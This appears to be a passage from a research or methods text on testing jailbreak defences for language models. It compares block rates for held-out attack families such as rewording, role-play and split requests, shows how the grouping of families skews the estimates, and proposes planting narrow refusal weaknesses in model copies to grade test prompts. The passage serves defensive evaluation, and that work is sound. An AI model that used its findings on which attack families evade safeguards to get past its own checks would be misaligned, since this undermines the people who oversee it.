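The usual test would give a block rate of 98%, but the rate for mutation families left out of training is 77% on average, and only 59% for split requests. Training on the other families removed most of the risk from rewording and role-play, but it barely helped with splitting.

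The tester should report the success rates as well as the gap, because a defence that fails half the time whether or not it has trained on a family has a gap of zero. The tester should also report results for harmless requests. If Obidov and colleagues had reported only attacks, ordinary fine-tuning on their 120 prompts would have looked like the best defence in the comparison. The fine-tuned OpenChat-3.5 rejected 99.6% of attacks, including the unfamiliar kinds, but accepted only 11% of harmless instructions.

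The example also has only four families, however many prompts the tester sends. More prompts would make the 41% more precise, but a fifth family could still behave like rewording or like splitting. (New combinations of familiar operators are a separate matter, which the coupling rate measures.)

### What counts as a family

The average depends heavily on how the tester groups the operators. Suppose the tester divides rewording into four families, for synonyms, paraphrases, word order and tense. Whichever one is left out, the other three remain in training and teach the defence nearly the same thing, so attacks from it succeed only 3% of the time. The average over the seven families is then

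(4 × 3% + 10% + 35% + 41%) ÷ 7 = 14%

The estimate has fallen from 23% to 14% although the defence and the attacks are the same.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar effect in probes that detect malicious prompts. Two of his datasets contain plain harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71% when he left one dataset at a time out of training but 45% when he left out both, because the two are so similar that training on one helps with the other. For two datasets of jailbreaks, accuracy was almost the same either way (71% and 70%). One consists largely of role-play and the other of jailbreaks in several languages, so training on one apparently helped little with the other, even though both are called jailbreaks.

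A detector may do well on an attack family left out of its training because that family shares an aim with the others. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left out one of four attack families at a time, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so a detector that recognises this aim could catch them all, however they are worded. The result is useful to a developer who wants to stop leaks, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks with many different aims.

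One way to check a grouping is to train a copy of the model on each family alone and test it on the others. If training on either of two families protects against both, they probably belong together. The tester shouldn't run this check on the defence under test, because merging families until none protects against another would guarantee a poor result. It's better to fix the grouping beforehand, based on how the operators work and on results from other models.

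Even with a sensible grouping, a tester can leave out only families that somebody has already thought of. If nobody in the example had thought of splitting requests, the tester would have found an average success rate of 17% for the other three families and missed the one that succeeds 41% of the time. Fomin likewise warns that a small gap doesn't guarantee safety in use, because his test doesn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

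### Planting weaknesses to grade the prompts

A tester can also test the prompts instead of the defence by planting known weaknesses in copies of the model and counting how many the prompts reveal.

Researchers have planted faults in other neural networks to judge the quality of test data. *DeepMutation* (2018) does this by altering either the training data or training program before the network learns, or the finished network itself. Its experiments cover three networks that classify small images. *DeepMetis* (2021) adds inputs to a test set to raise its mutation score, and *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) tries to make the analysis faster. Published examples for the safeguards of language models seem scarce. Kahani and Bagherzadeh came close by removing restrictions from systems of cooperating models, but they were grading tests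 of coordination, not jailbreak prompts.

To adapt the method, a tester could retrain one copy of the model to stop refusing requests in a certain kind of disguise, and another to overlook one category of harm. Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse mathematics questions, and a tester could avoid making dangerous copies by planting the weaknesses in a harmless refusal like that.

The tester also needs a rule for when the prompts have revealed a weakness, because a few may succeed on the original model too. Suppose 2% of prompts succeed on the original. Six or more successes in 100 independent prompts would then occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the tester could require at least six on the weakened copy. If the prompts meet this standard for 6 of 20 planted weaknesses, their score is 30%, and the original model's 98% block rate is poor evidence that it has no such weaknesses.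 The same block rate would be much stronger evidence if the prompts revealed 19 of the 20.

This could also show when training has made a set of prompts useless for testing. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a generator's prompts by recognizing their style. The tester plants a weakness in a copy of the model, so that it accepts reworded requests in general but still refuses ones in that style. The generator's prompts will fail on the copy despite the weakness, so the developer will know that new prompts are needed.

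The planted weaknesses have to be narrow. If retraining weakens a copy's refusals in general, almost any prompt will reveal it, and the prompts will get an undeservedly high score. A tester can check that each copy still refuses plain harmful requests. The weakness must also change the copy's behavior, since a copy that behaves exactly like the original is an equivalent mutant.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to create real but hard-to-detect faults in ordinary programs. A language model is shown the existing tests and asked to write a faulty version of the program. The tests count as having a serious gap if they miss the fault but a larger set of tests catches it. For safeguards, someone who had studied the test prompts could make copies of a safeguard with weaknesses the prompts seemed likely to miss. A larger, separate collection of attacks could then confirm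 that the copies were weaker than the original.

Planted weaknesses are limited to those somebody thought of, and they may not resemble the ones that ordinary training leaves. *DeepMutation* left comparing its planted faults with human mistakes to future work. A score based on planted weaknesses would therefore need checking against real attacks, as a coverage measure would.
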